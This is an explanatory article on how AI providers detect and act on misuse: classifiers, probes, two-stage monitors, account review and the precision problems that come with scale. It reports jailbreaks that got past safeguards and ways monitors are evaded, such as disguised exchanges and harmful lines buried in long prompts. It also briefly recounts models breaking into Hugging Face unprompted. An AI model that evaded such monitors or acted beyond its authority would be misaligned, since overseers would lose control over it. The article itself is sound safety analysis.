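# Monitoring misuse of AI systems at scale, and when to restrict access

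## What misuse is, and what a provider can see and do about it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run general-purpose AI models as online services. Some users want help with fraud, computer break-ins, abusive images or weapons. A company that monitors for misuse screens the traffic on its service, investigates what looks suspicious and cuts off the people it judges to be doing harm. The alternative is to restrict access in advance, which denies a capability to some or all users regardless of what they intend to do with it.

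Email providers and credit card companies faced a similar choice earlier, with spam and stolen cards. AI models differ in how general they are. A marketing department and a scammer can use the same model, and their requests can look much alike.

### What counts as misuse

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes accidents and incompetence, so a nurse who copies a wrong dose from a chatbot has not misused it, though she may do great harm. An attempt to cause harm is still misuse if it fails, as when a phishing campaign fools nobody. Anderljung and Hazell point out that the law, too, often punishes attempts, including those of an incompetent assassin.

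"Harmful" is the harder half of the definition to pin down, because people disagree about what harm is. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that the concept is contentious and political, and try to keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise. Even so, one of their own examples shows the difficulty. The US government restricts chip exports to China partly to prevent what it regards as misuse in surveillance, but the Chinese government, which runs the surveillance, presumably considers that use legitimate.

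A provider's rules usually prohibit more than the definition of misuse covers. In 2023, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 rejected a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, with a notice that the request might not follow the content policy. The picture probably would not have hurt anyone. A provider may not want this kind of use even when it isn't misuse, so a company's count of rule violations is not a count of misuse.

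A model that acts without authority is a different problem. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The break-in caused harm, but no customer had told the models to do it, so there was no user with a harmful purpose for a monitoring team to find.

Whether an act is misuse can also depend on its purpose. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a machine-learning system that designs drug molecules, and reversed the setting that penalises toxicity. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, it had produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. The researchers wanted to know what would happen, so this was not misuse under the definition. A poisoner who did the same thing would have been misusing the system, even though the list would have been the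 same.

### The burglar and the administrator

Anderljung and Hazell briefly mention a harder case, in which someone asks a language model, "what are the most effective ways to hack this network?" Suppose a burglar asks this about a company whose servers he wants to rob, and the company's network administrator asks the same question because she wants to fix the security holes. Only the burglar is misusing the model under the definition, but the wording is identical, and so is the best answer. The two differ in what they intend, which the provider cannot see.

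A provider doesn't have all the facts it would need to apply the definition directly, so it has to infer intention from signs such as whether the account belongs to a security firm, what else its holder has asked, and whether the holder goes on to probe someone else's network. Any of these signs can mislead. An intruder can claim to be the network's administrator, and the real administrator may be asking from a new personal account with no history. An administrator who lost her job last week is even harder to identify as a threat, because her purpose has changed but her account, past questions and knowledge of the network are still those of a legitimate user.

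Misuse is harder to tell apart from legitimate use in some fields than in others. Spear phishing, the writing of deceptive messages tailored to one victim, is near the hard end, because a good phishing email reads much like a marketing email and a filter strict enough to stop the first would interfere with the second. Anderljung and Hazell put DeepNude, an application that edits photographs of people to make them appear nude, at the other end. Almost no requests to DeepNude are innocent, so the provider can act on the request alone.

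### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three steps, which they call the Misuse Chain, and each step offers a chance to intervene. First, somebody acquires the capabilities needed for the act. Then the act causes harm. Afterwards, others respond by punishing the culprit, compensating the victim or changing the rules. A shorter companion piece, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, applies the chain to pornographic deepfakes. At the capability step, the company that runs an image generator can block sexual imagery and decline to publish the model for download. At the harm step, a social network can identify the fakes and stop people from sharing them. At the response step, courts can punish the person who made the fakes, and the company can revoke that person's access.

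Some of the capabilities in the first step do not come from AI. A list of toxins is of little use to someone who cannot get the ingredients, and a thousand invented political comments do little without accounts to post them from. People who have nothing to do with AI can therefore also interrupt the chain. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), the journal version of the paper, gives the example of DNA synthesis firms, which could screen their orders.

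An AI provider acts mostly at the first step, where it controls who can use the model and for what. The harm itself usually happens elsewhere, such as on a social network, at a bank or in a victim's inbox. The provider can still make the later steps easier. It can watermark the model's output with a statistical pattern that a detector can pick up, or keep a database of outputs to match against text found online. But a second model can paraphrase a watermark away, and a database of everything users have generated is a privacy problem. At the response step, the provider can ban users and share what it knows. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* team describes its work as a sequence of this kind: detect suspicious activity, investigate it, work out who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards, and share the findings with governments and others when relevant.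 A ban belongs to two steps, because it responds to the last offence and removes the capability for the next one, at least until the offender opens another account.

A provider that acts early in the chain knows less than people who act later, who can see what the culprit did with the output, so it has to stop whole classes of request, some of them harmless. For this reason, Anderljung and Hazell prefer to leave misuse to the later steps where those work. They accept restrictions on capabilities where the harm would be severe, where the later steps are too weak, or where the restriction barely affects legitimate use, and they offer a formula for weighing these considerations. Their example of weak later steps is nuclear weapons. Defence against a warhead is unreliable and retaliation risks escalation, so states try to keep the capability itself from spreading.

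Anderljung and Hazell's paper was written when a chatbot mostly produced text and a person had to act on it. OpenAI now sells personal agents called dots, which act without waiting for a prompt. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), each dot has its own cloud computer for browsing the web. With the user's permission, it can sign in to accounts on websites and make purchases, though the user has to confirm every payment. When someone uses such an agent for fraud, part of the harmful act takes place on the provider's machines. The first two steps of the chain then overlap, and the provider can watch more of the second than Anderljung and Hazell had reason to assume.

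### Hosted and open-weight models

This monitoring requires a hosted model, one that runs on the provider's machines or a cloud partner's. Every request reaches a computer that the provider controls, so the provider can log it, block it or cut off the sender's access.

Most obviously, a provider can see the text of the conversation. OpenAI (2026) states in its privacy policy that it collects users' prompts, along with the account holder's name, contact details, credentials, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. ConductAtlas' *Sensitive data inference from user inputs*, an outside summary of the policy, also lists IP addresses, device identifiers and usage logs, and names safety monitoring as one purpose. The provider can also see the timing of requests. Two hundred near-identical requests in a minute suggest a script, whatever they are about. If the model can act as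 well as write, the provider can also see its tool calls, which are instructions for other software to run a search, open a page or execute code. The provider can record what a tool does on the provider's own machines, but if the tool runs on the customer's computer, the provider sees little more than the instruction and whatever result comes back.

Providers can see a good deal about their users, but there are gaps. Mediasat reports that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users and more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, so only about one user in twelve pays. The rest don't have to leave a payment record, and when an employer pays for a business plan, the card doesn't identify the individual user. Many requests also reach the model through other companies' products, using an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another.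 The provider then sees the company's account, and the person misusing the model may be one of that company's customers.

Some customers also do not want the provider to keep their conversations. At its developer conference in September 2026, OpenAI presented a product called Private Intelligence. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026) describes it in one line as safety review without storage of the content. If that description is accurate, a system could still check a request as it arrives, but an investigator who learned of a new kind of attack probably could not go back to last month's conversations.

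With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the developer sees none of these things. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GPT-4-era guide for policymakers, observes that nobody can reliably oversee how people modify or use a model once it is open. Its safeguards are also easy to remove. A user can often switch off the filters by changing a few lines of code, and Clifford cites research in which undoing the safety training of several of Meta's Llama models cost less than $200. The developer can't take the model back either, because other people already have copies.

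Some use of open-weight models can still be monitored, because the models need computers to run on. A company that runs one for paying customers can monitor its own traffic just as OpenAI can, and Anderljung and Hazell suggest that cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power. But users can choose a host that doesn't monitor its traffic, or buy the hardware themselves. In either case, others can still intervene at later steps of the chain. For example, a social network can delete a deepfake without knowing which model made it.

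### From a refusal to a pause

What a provider does about misuse ranges from declining one request to stopping work on a model. In order of how much each measure halts at a stroke:

1. Refusal. The provider trains the model to decline certain requests, for instance on examples of how to answer them. The conversation continues and the user keeps the account.
2. A blocked reply. Separate software checks the request or the answer and stops it, even if the model itself was willing to help.
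3. An account ban. Clifford describes the usual approach to it: a filter repeatedly blocks someone's requests, the provider marks the account as high-risk, and a warning or a temporary cut in access may come first. A ban also ends whatever legitimate use the person was making of the service.
4. Tiered access, in which different classes of user get different capabilities. Anderljung and Hazell sketch a version for drug design: the system withholds compounds above some level of toxicity, and researchers who work on antidotes can apply for approval to see them.
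5. Withdrawal. The provider removes a released model or feature from all users.
6. A pause, meaning a temporary stop to release, training or the company's own internal use until a stated condition is met.

Ordering these measures from narrow to broad can be misleading. A refusal stops only one exchange, but the provider trains refusals into the model that everyone uses, so administrators asking about their own networks are refused along with intruders. Over a year, this may prevent more legitimate use than a few thousand bans. Users also get around the narrow measures most often. Clifford notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety work for GPT-4 and reduced rule-breaking responses by 82%, but users found a jailbreak, a form of words that defeats the safeguards, within 24 hours of its release. That was in 2023 and is weak evidence about today's filters, but it explains why the list includes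 broader measures.

### Scale, and four measures of error

User figures for these services come from the companies that sell them. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* that the company had more than one billion weekly active users and reached 2.5 million businesses. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put weekly users at 1.2 billion. Google claims a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* rightly warns against comparing weekly and monthly figures. Counts of people also leave out much of the traffic. Earlier in the year, when GPT-5.4 was its current model, OpenAI reported that its APIs alone processed more than 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute.

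No staff could read all of a provider's traffic, so software has to sort it first. The software misses some misuse and flags some people who have done nothing wrong. Four terms help describe how well it works. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is misuse. Recall is the share of real misuse that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate traffic that the detector flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be real misuse.

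A detector might try to distinguish attackers from administrators among the users who ask how to hack a network. Its recall is the fraction of attackers it flags, and its false-positive rate is the fraction of administrators it flags. Precision, the fraction of flagged users who are attackers, also depends on the base rate. When attackers are rare, even a good detector may flag mostly administrators. A provider can estimate precision by having people check a sample of the flags. Recall is much harder to establish because it requires a count of the attackers nobody noticed.

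## How providers detect misuse

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in July 2026, describes several safeguards against misuse. If someone asks how to break into a particular company's network, the model may decline. A fast classifier checks whether the exchange touches on a dangerous subject and, if it does, passes it to a slower, more careful model, which can cut off the reply. Later, other software reviews the account's activity over time, and sometimes an employee does too. Anthropic and Google also run checks that need little compute before ones that need more, though they arrange them differently.

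| Step | When it acts | What it examines | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | In real time | The conversation so far | A declined request |
| Cheap first check (a probe or small classifier) | In real time | Every exchange | A second check |
| Costlier second check | In real time | Exchanges that the first check flagged | A blocked reply, sometimes partway through |
| Review of stored traffic | Afterwards | Many conversations, usually one user's | A report for a human reviewer |
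| Account scoring | Afterwards | An account's record of flags and attempts | Stricter filters or fewer capabilities |
| Human investigation | Afterwards | Cases that software or outsiders bring up | A warning or a ban |

When providers check a conversation in real time, they have only the unfinished conversation to judge, and they can't retract a sentence the user has already read. Later checks can use weeks of activity, but the harm may have happened by then.

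### Refusals

OpenAI uses real conversations, synthetic ones and mixtures of the two, all built around threat scenarios, to train its models to refuse harmful requests. It trains its classifiers separately, so that a request that gets past one safeguard is less likely to get past the other.

An attacker and a network administrator might both ask how intruders get into networks, so either answering fully or refusing works badly. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, a training method that focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the user is malicious. The model can then explain in general terms how intruders get in and leave out the working detail. OpenAI compared this with o3, an earlier model it had trained to refuse, and found the new replies safer, especially on dual-use requests, which can serve harmless or harmful ends.

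GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September 2026, has a stricter setting for accounts that the company considers higher-risk. Under this setting, the model declines most dual-use security work that it would do for other users, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A provider's conclusions about an account after one conversation can therefore change what the model refuses in the next. On OpenAI's own test of the most dangerous biology requests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety, up from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the previous family. Its score for avoiding needless refusals of harmless biology questions fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

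Refusal training alone used to work poorly against people who tried to defeat it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried a large set of jailbreaks on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and its training stopped only 14% of them. OpenAI reports that its model Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessors, but the company still adds other checks around the model.

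### Training a classifier from written rules

Classifiers learn from examples, but real conversations about building chemical weapons are scarce, so Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic generated their own. They started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while forbidden content includes how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals.

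Next, Sharma and colleagues had a language model without refusal training write requests in every category and answer them. They multiplied these examples by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them, had a model invent further attacks, and added harmless text from contractors. Finally, they fine-tuned language models on all of this text to distinguish permitted content from forbidden content. They found the permitted categories essential, because a classifier that learns only what to forbid blocks too much. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples.

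Anthropic placed two such classifiers around the model. One read the user's request, and the other read the reply as it was generated, estimating at every token the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the system stopped the reply mid-sentence. During testing, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged a reply, and one tester's apparent success depended on that error.

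The paper covers two versions of the system, and their results are easy to confuse. Outside testers attacked the early version for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Anthropic gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly every question in a field. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But this version also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, which made it unusable as a product.

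The later version covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and by more on questions about chemistry. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, it stopped over 95% of jailbreaks, compared with 14% for refusal training, but nobody had spent thousands of hours trying to break this version.

### A cheap check in front of an expensive one

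Running a second language model over every exchange takes a lot of computation, and most exchanges don't need it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, which applies a lightweight check to all traffic and a more computationally intensive one only to what the first check flags. The first check can be oversensitive because when it wrongly flags an exchange, the provider uses only a little more computing time and the user still gets an answer.

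The successor also uses an exchange classifier, which assesses each part of the reply together with the request. Anthropic built it because testers had got past the older system with replies that looked harmless on their own and made sense only alongside the request. Such disguises can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack that hid the content of the exchange, and to 32% under another. Because the loss differed so much between the two, Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

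The cheapest check is a probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry information about the text. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the activations, w the weights and b the constant, while σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open-weight Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations.

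A probe that works during a reply is hard to train because each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token, and a harmful conversation may open with the same words as a harmless one. Anthropic averages the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word does not set off an alarm. It also weights the training towards the passages where the probe gives the highest scores for harm. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score even if the conversation later becomes harmful, and the training heavily penalises a high score in an exchange that stays harmless.

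Anthropic's finished system for guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a probe to monitor every exchange. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and the system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and Haiku at 45%. In earlier tests, a similar pair caught more jailbreaks than either part alone, apparently because a probe and a separate language model tend to make different mistakes.

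Anthropic tested four designs. In the table below, an attack counts as a high-risk jailbreak if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions about weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts by testers | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
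| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about one-fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier does, but its gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the two-stage design without a probe, they would have found one or two, so the result doesn't show that the probe made the system harder to break. Even at the older design's rate, they would have found fewer than four. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounties between rounds. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. The bounty programme had not produced one for the design without a probe either, but experts working outside the programme did find one, with much effort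 and automated tools.

The 0.05% flag rate, or one query in 2,000, comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, a trial in which Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, and the two designs in between flagged slightly less than the final one. The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it isn't a false-positive rate, though the false-positive rate can't be much higher as long as nearly all traffic is legitimate. It also doesn't indicate recall, the share of harmful queries that the system flags.

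All these numbers come from Anthropic, which recruited outsiders to attack its systems but chose the questions and the grading method and published the results itself. The classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so other safeguards have to deal with requests for things like phishing emails.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Harmless and harmful requests are harder to separate in cybersecurity. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only what the user sends to the model.

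Long prompts were their main difficulty. A user can paste an entire codebase into Gemini, and a harmful request may take up one line of it. If a simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, that line barely affects the result. Such a probe missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. Training on long prompts helped, but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues instead changed how the probe combines its scores. The design they selected computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest one, so a short harmful passage still stands out. It missed 3% of the long attacks, although they had trained it only on short prompts.

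They compared the probes with full Gemini models, which they had instructed to classify the same prompts.

| Error on test prompts | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged by mistake | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions flagged by mistake | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Plain attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
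| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Attacks missed after a model had disguised them | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| Weighted error overall | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

Flash and Pro have slightly better overall scores than the probes, although the paper claims in places that its probes beat language models. The paper also calls the two "comparable", which is fairer, and impressive for a check that costs less than a ten-thousandth as much. The overall score depends on a judgement about which errors matter. Google's researchers weighted a mistaken flag on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and almost every user is doing something else. They treated a mistaken flag on a harmless security question as the least serious error, so the weighting protects the network administrator least.

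Google's two-stage version differs slightly from Anthropic's. The probe passes prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model produced a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide and overlap.

Every method in the comparison missed a substantial share of the disguised attacks or raised many false alarms elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has since added probes against cyber misuse to its public Gemini services, but the paper reports results from tests, not from live use.

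### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

Anthropic's probe estimates how likely an exchange is to be harmful, while the first stage of OpenAI's monitor only identifies the subject. It flags anything related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, so both a virology student's homework and a plan to poison someone go on to the second stage. There, a model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner classifies the reply using a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it belongs to a high-risk category. In biology, the blocked categories include help with some laboratory work that also has legitimate uses. Vetted organisations can apply for wider access.

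Sol and Terra, the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, have an extra check for higher-risk uses. If a probe detects signs that the model may be about to produce something harmful, the text stops appearing on the user's screen while the safety reasoner examines the conversation. The reply then either continues or ends.

OpenAI measured the recall of the two stages together on deliberately difficult test cases. The monitor caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. In biology, it caught 87.7% from the prompt and 89.7% from the reply, so examining both caught more than examining either alone. The cases came from borderline real traffic, OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples, so the figures measure how well the monitor catches kinds of misuse that OpenAI already knows about. The card gives no false-positive rate beside them, and a monitor can always increase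 recall by raising more false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges, though, that Sol's cyber safeguards, which block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, can hinder legitimate users. It lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Outside testers had more success against this system than OpenAI's own tests suggested. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found worked on 10% of a set of cyber tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. AISI had help that a criminal would lack, including the exact wording of the policy and immediate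 feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI published this finding in its own system card. It is better evidence about the cyber safeguards than the recall figure, because AISI looked for cases that OpenAI had not thought of.

### One monitor for many rules

Providers have far more rules than sets of training examples, so they often give a general-purpose language model a written rule and ask whether a conversation breaks it. The model's judgments may be biased. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of moderation on online platforms, cites research in which some models trained on human feedback labelled too much text abusive, while some trained only to follow instructions labelled too little.

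Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested whether training a model on one rule makes it better at applying others. They trained Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, to answer questions such as whether a user was seeking help with a cyberattack, with a single token for yes or no. They then tested the models on a question that had not been in their training, whether an AI agent had done something dangerous that nobody had requested. Training on cyberattack examples produced 75% of the improvement that training directly on the new question would have produced. Adding cyberattack examples helped even when they outnumbered examples of the new task by 14 to 1. Less closely related training data generally helped less.

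The training also caused two kinds of error. Some models that had learned to spot cyberattacks also flagged chemical threats and misinformation when asked only about cyberattacks. Others kept answering the old question when asked a new one. When Martin and Roger asked a trained model whether the user in a conversation about cyberattacks was French, it still answered yes if the conversation was harmful. Further training in following ordinary instructions mostly removed both errors.

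Training on several rules seems to produce better monitors, provided that the rules are related and the model can still follow new ones. The evidence that this helps detect misuse is indirect. The main test concerned agents acting without authority, and the two researchers, one at Anthropic and the other in its fellowship programme, did not experiment on the monitors used on commercial services.

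### Reviewing conversations afterwards

Some misuse isn't visible in any single exchange. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm that cheats advertisers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looked for such cases after it enabled Claude to operate a computer.

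A language model summarises each interaction. It reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images to a few hundred tokens, which record what the user wanted and what happened as a result. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites the interactions that support its conclusion. If the report looks worrying, an employee reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and can then warn or ban the user.

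Anthropic also instructs the model to flag overtly harmful behaviour that is not on its list of harms. The system picked up attempts to buy ingredients for explosives this way. A classifier trained on a fixed set of harms would be less likely to catch unlisted ones.

A reviewer who relies on a summary can't see what it leaves out. Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of them accurate enough to decide whether harm was involved, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on whole accounts "highly reliable", but gave no comparable figures and acknowledged that the quality of these reports is harder to measure. Martin and Roger later found that training a model to classify harm also made it less likely to omit dangerous actions from its summaries.

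Apart from the work of known testers, the worst behaviour that Anthropic's reviewers had found by early 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. There may have been nothing worse to find, or the reviewers may have missed it because they looked mainly at what the system had flagged. A later section covers how providers recognise a harmful project spread across many innocent-looking requests.

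### Blocking a reply and finding a misuser

The recall figures and flag rates above count prompts and exchanges, not the people a provider has identified. A provider can be good at detecting harmful exchanges and bad at identifying the people behind them, or the reverse. If a classifier blocks the burglar's question, he doesn't get his answer, but the provider may still not know that he is a burglar. He can rephrase the question, open another account or go to another company. The administrator's question may also trigger the block.

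One request for dual-use help may mean little, but repeated attempts to build a chain of exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, are stronger evidence of misuse, so the provider has to look at the whole account. When an account passes certain risk thresholds, OpenAI runs a deeper automated review and sometimes has an employee look at it. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, cut off advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or suspend the user. It can also invite the user to apply for trusted access, which gives a real administrator a way to avoid these restrictions. OpenAI describes enforcement against whole accounts as "a coarse tool", because valuable defensive work can look suspicious too.

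When requests come through another company's product, many people may share one account, so monitoring by account may not show who is misusing the model. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier to each of their users. OpenAI can then act against a user who misuses the model without restricting the company's other users. This works only if the business sends the identifiers.

An investigation can also begin after the harm has occurred. A bank might trace a wave of fraud to a set of emails and ask an AI provider whether its model wrote them. The provider would search for the matching conversations, if it had kept them, and might find that its classifiers had flagged none of them. The victims would already have lost their money, but the case could still help the provider improve its real-time checks. OpenAI includes conversations from its investigators in the test set for its monitor,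 to make sure that the monitor catches the same kind of case next time.

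## What growing volume does to detection

On a large service, even a very small error rate produces many errors. Suppose a provider's users hold one billion conversations a day and one in a million is misuse, or 1,000 a day. (These numbers are invented.) A detector with 95% recall flags 950 of those cases. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000,000 legitimate conversations. Only about one flag in a thousand is correct, even though the detector judges 99.9% of all conversations correctly.

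With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When misuse is rare, precision depends mostly on how r/f, the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate, compares with the number of legitimate conversations per case of misuse. Here r/f is 950, and there are a million legitimate conversations per case. For half the flags to be correct, the two numbers would have to be about equal.

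Now the provider adds a second check, which examines only what the first one flagged. It has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first check's. It keeps 855 of the 950 true flags and about 1,000 of the million false ones, so precision rises to 46%. If an employee spends five minutes on each flagged case, the first check alone creates about 83,000 hours of work a day, which would require more than 10,000 full-time reviewers. With both checks, the work falls to about 155 hours a day, or 20 reviewers. However, the second check misses 95 cases of misuse that the first had caught.

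### When both checks make the same mistakes

This improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. A network administrator's question about break-ins may trigger the first check because it reads like an attacker's, and a second check trained on the same rules may flag it for the same reason. In every row of this table, the second check has a false-positive rate of 0.1% across all traffic and keeps 855 true flags. The rows differ only in how many of the first check's mistakes the second check repeats.

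| First check's false flags that the second repeats | False flags left per day | Precision | Review hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 1,000 | 46% | 155 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8% | 905 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.8% | 8,400 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 83,000 |

Misses do less damage when both checks miss the same cases, because misuse escapes if either check misses it. If the second check missed the same 50 cases as the first, plus 50 others, the pair would catch 900 cases instead of 855.

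In Anthropic's two-stage system for weapons questions, the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges that the probe sent it. At the system's overall flag rate, a billion exchanges would still produce 500,000 flags. Cunningham and colleagues found signs that a probe and a separate classifier make different mistakes, but they compared the two on jailbreak attempts. Their result is better evidence about whether both miss the same attacks than about whether both raise the same false alarms, which cause most of the review work.

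A first check that uses little compute can also miss cases that the second would have caught. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this on attacks against websites. A rule-based filter forwarded the most unusual 20% of requests to a stronger model, Jev. The pair caught 73% of recent exploits, while Jev alone caught 98%. The pair caught only 29% of attacks that bypass a login, because the filter gave most of them the same score as ordinary traffic and did not forward them.

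### The argument that volume defeats monitoring

Monitoring may not keep up as traffic grows, because false flags increase too and the number of people who can review them is limited. The provider then has to flag fewer cases or let them wait, so more misuse gets through or is discovered too late.

If the illustrative service grew tenfold with the same mix of users, true and false flags would both grow tenfold, and precision would stay at 46%. Precision falls only if growth lowers the share of requests that are misuse, as when most new customers are ordinary office workers, or if it brings in more legitimate requests that look like misuse. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured both effects for a related problem, agents that follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider. One detector gave an attack a higher score than a harmless run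 about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of runs, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%. Precision also varied with the type of harmless run. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks.

A growing provider also tends to look for more kinds of misuse. Anthropic can run several classifiers on a conversation at once, each for a different harm, according to the overview of its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Ten classifiers that each flag 0.1% of legitimate traffic could together flag up to 1% of it.

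Better detectors reduce the number of flags, but growth in traffic can cancel that reduction. If traffic grew by just under 50%, Anthropic's final design would raise as many flags as its rebuilt older design did before the growth.

The number of reviewers is less fixed than the argument assumes, because a company whose revenue grows with its traffic can hire more of them. Still, Kath and colleagues describe reviewers on online platforms as often overwhelmed by the number of cases and the difficulty of applying complex rules consistently. There is little direct evidence about review queues at AI companies. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, used the account of a fictitious 13-year-old to file 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT answers and received one reply in two weeks (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). The test was small, used only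 one account, and measured replies rather than whether anyone had read the reports.

Even a slight shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. If 155 hours of work arrive each day and the staff can do 150, the backlog after 30 days is 150 hours, a full day's work for the entire staff, and it keeps growing.

When reviewers can't keep up, a provider can raise the score at which its detector flags a conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) argues that, in practice, providers set this threshold by how many false flags their reviewers can handle, and accept whatever recall results. The paper's own test lets a monitor flag up to 10% of harmless runs, which would mean 100 million false flags on a billion harmless conversations. A monitor that does well on such a test may therefore be useless on a large service.

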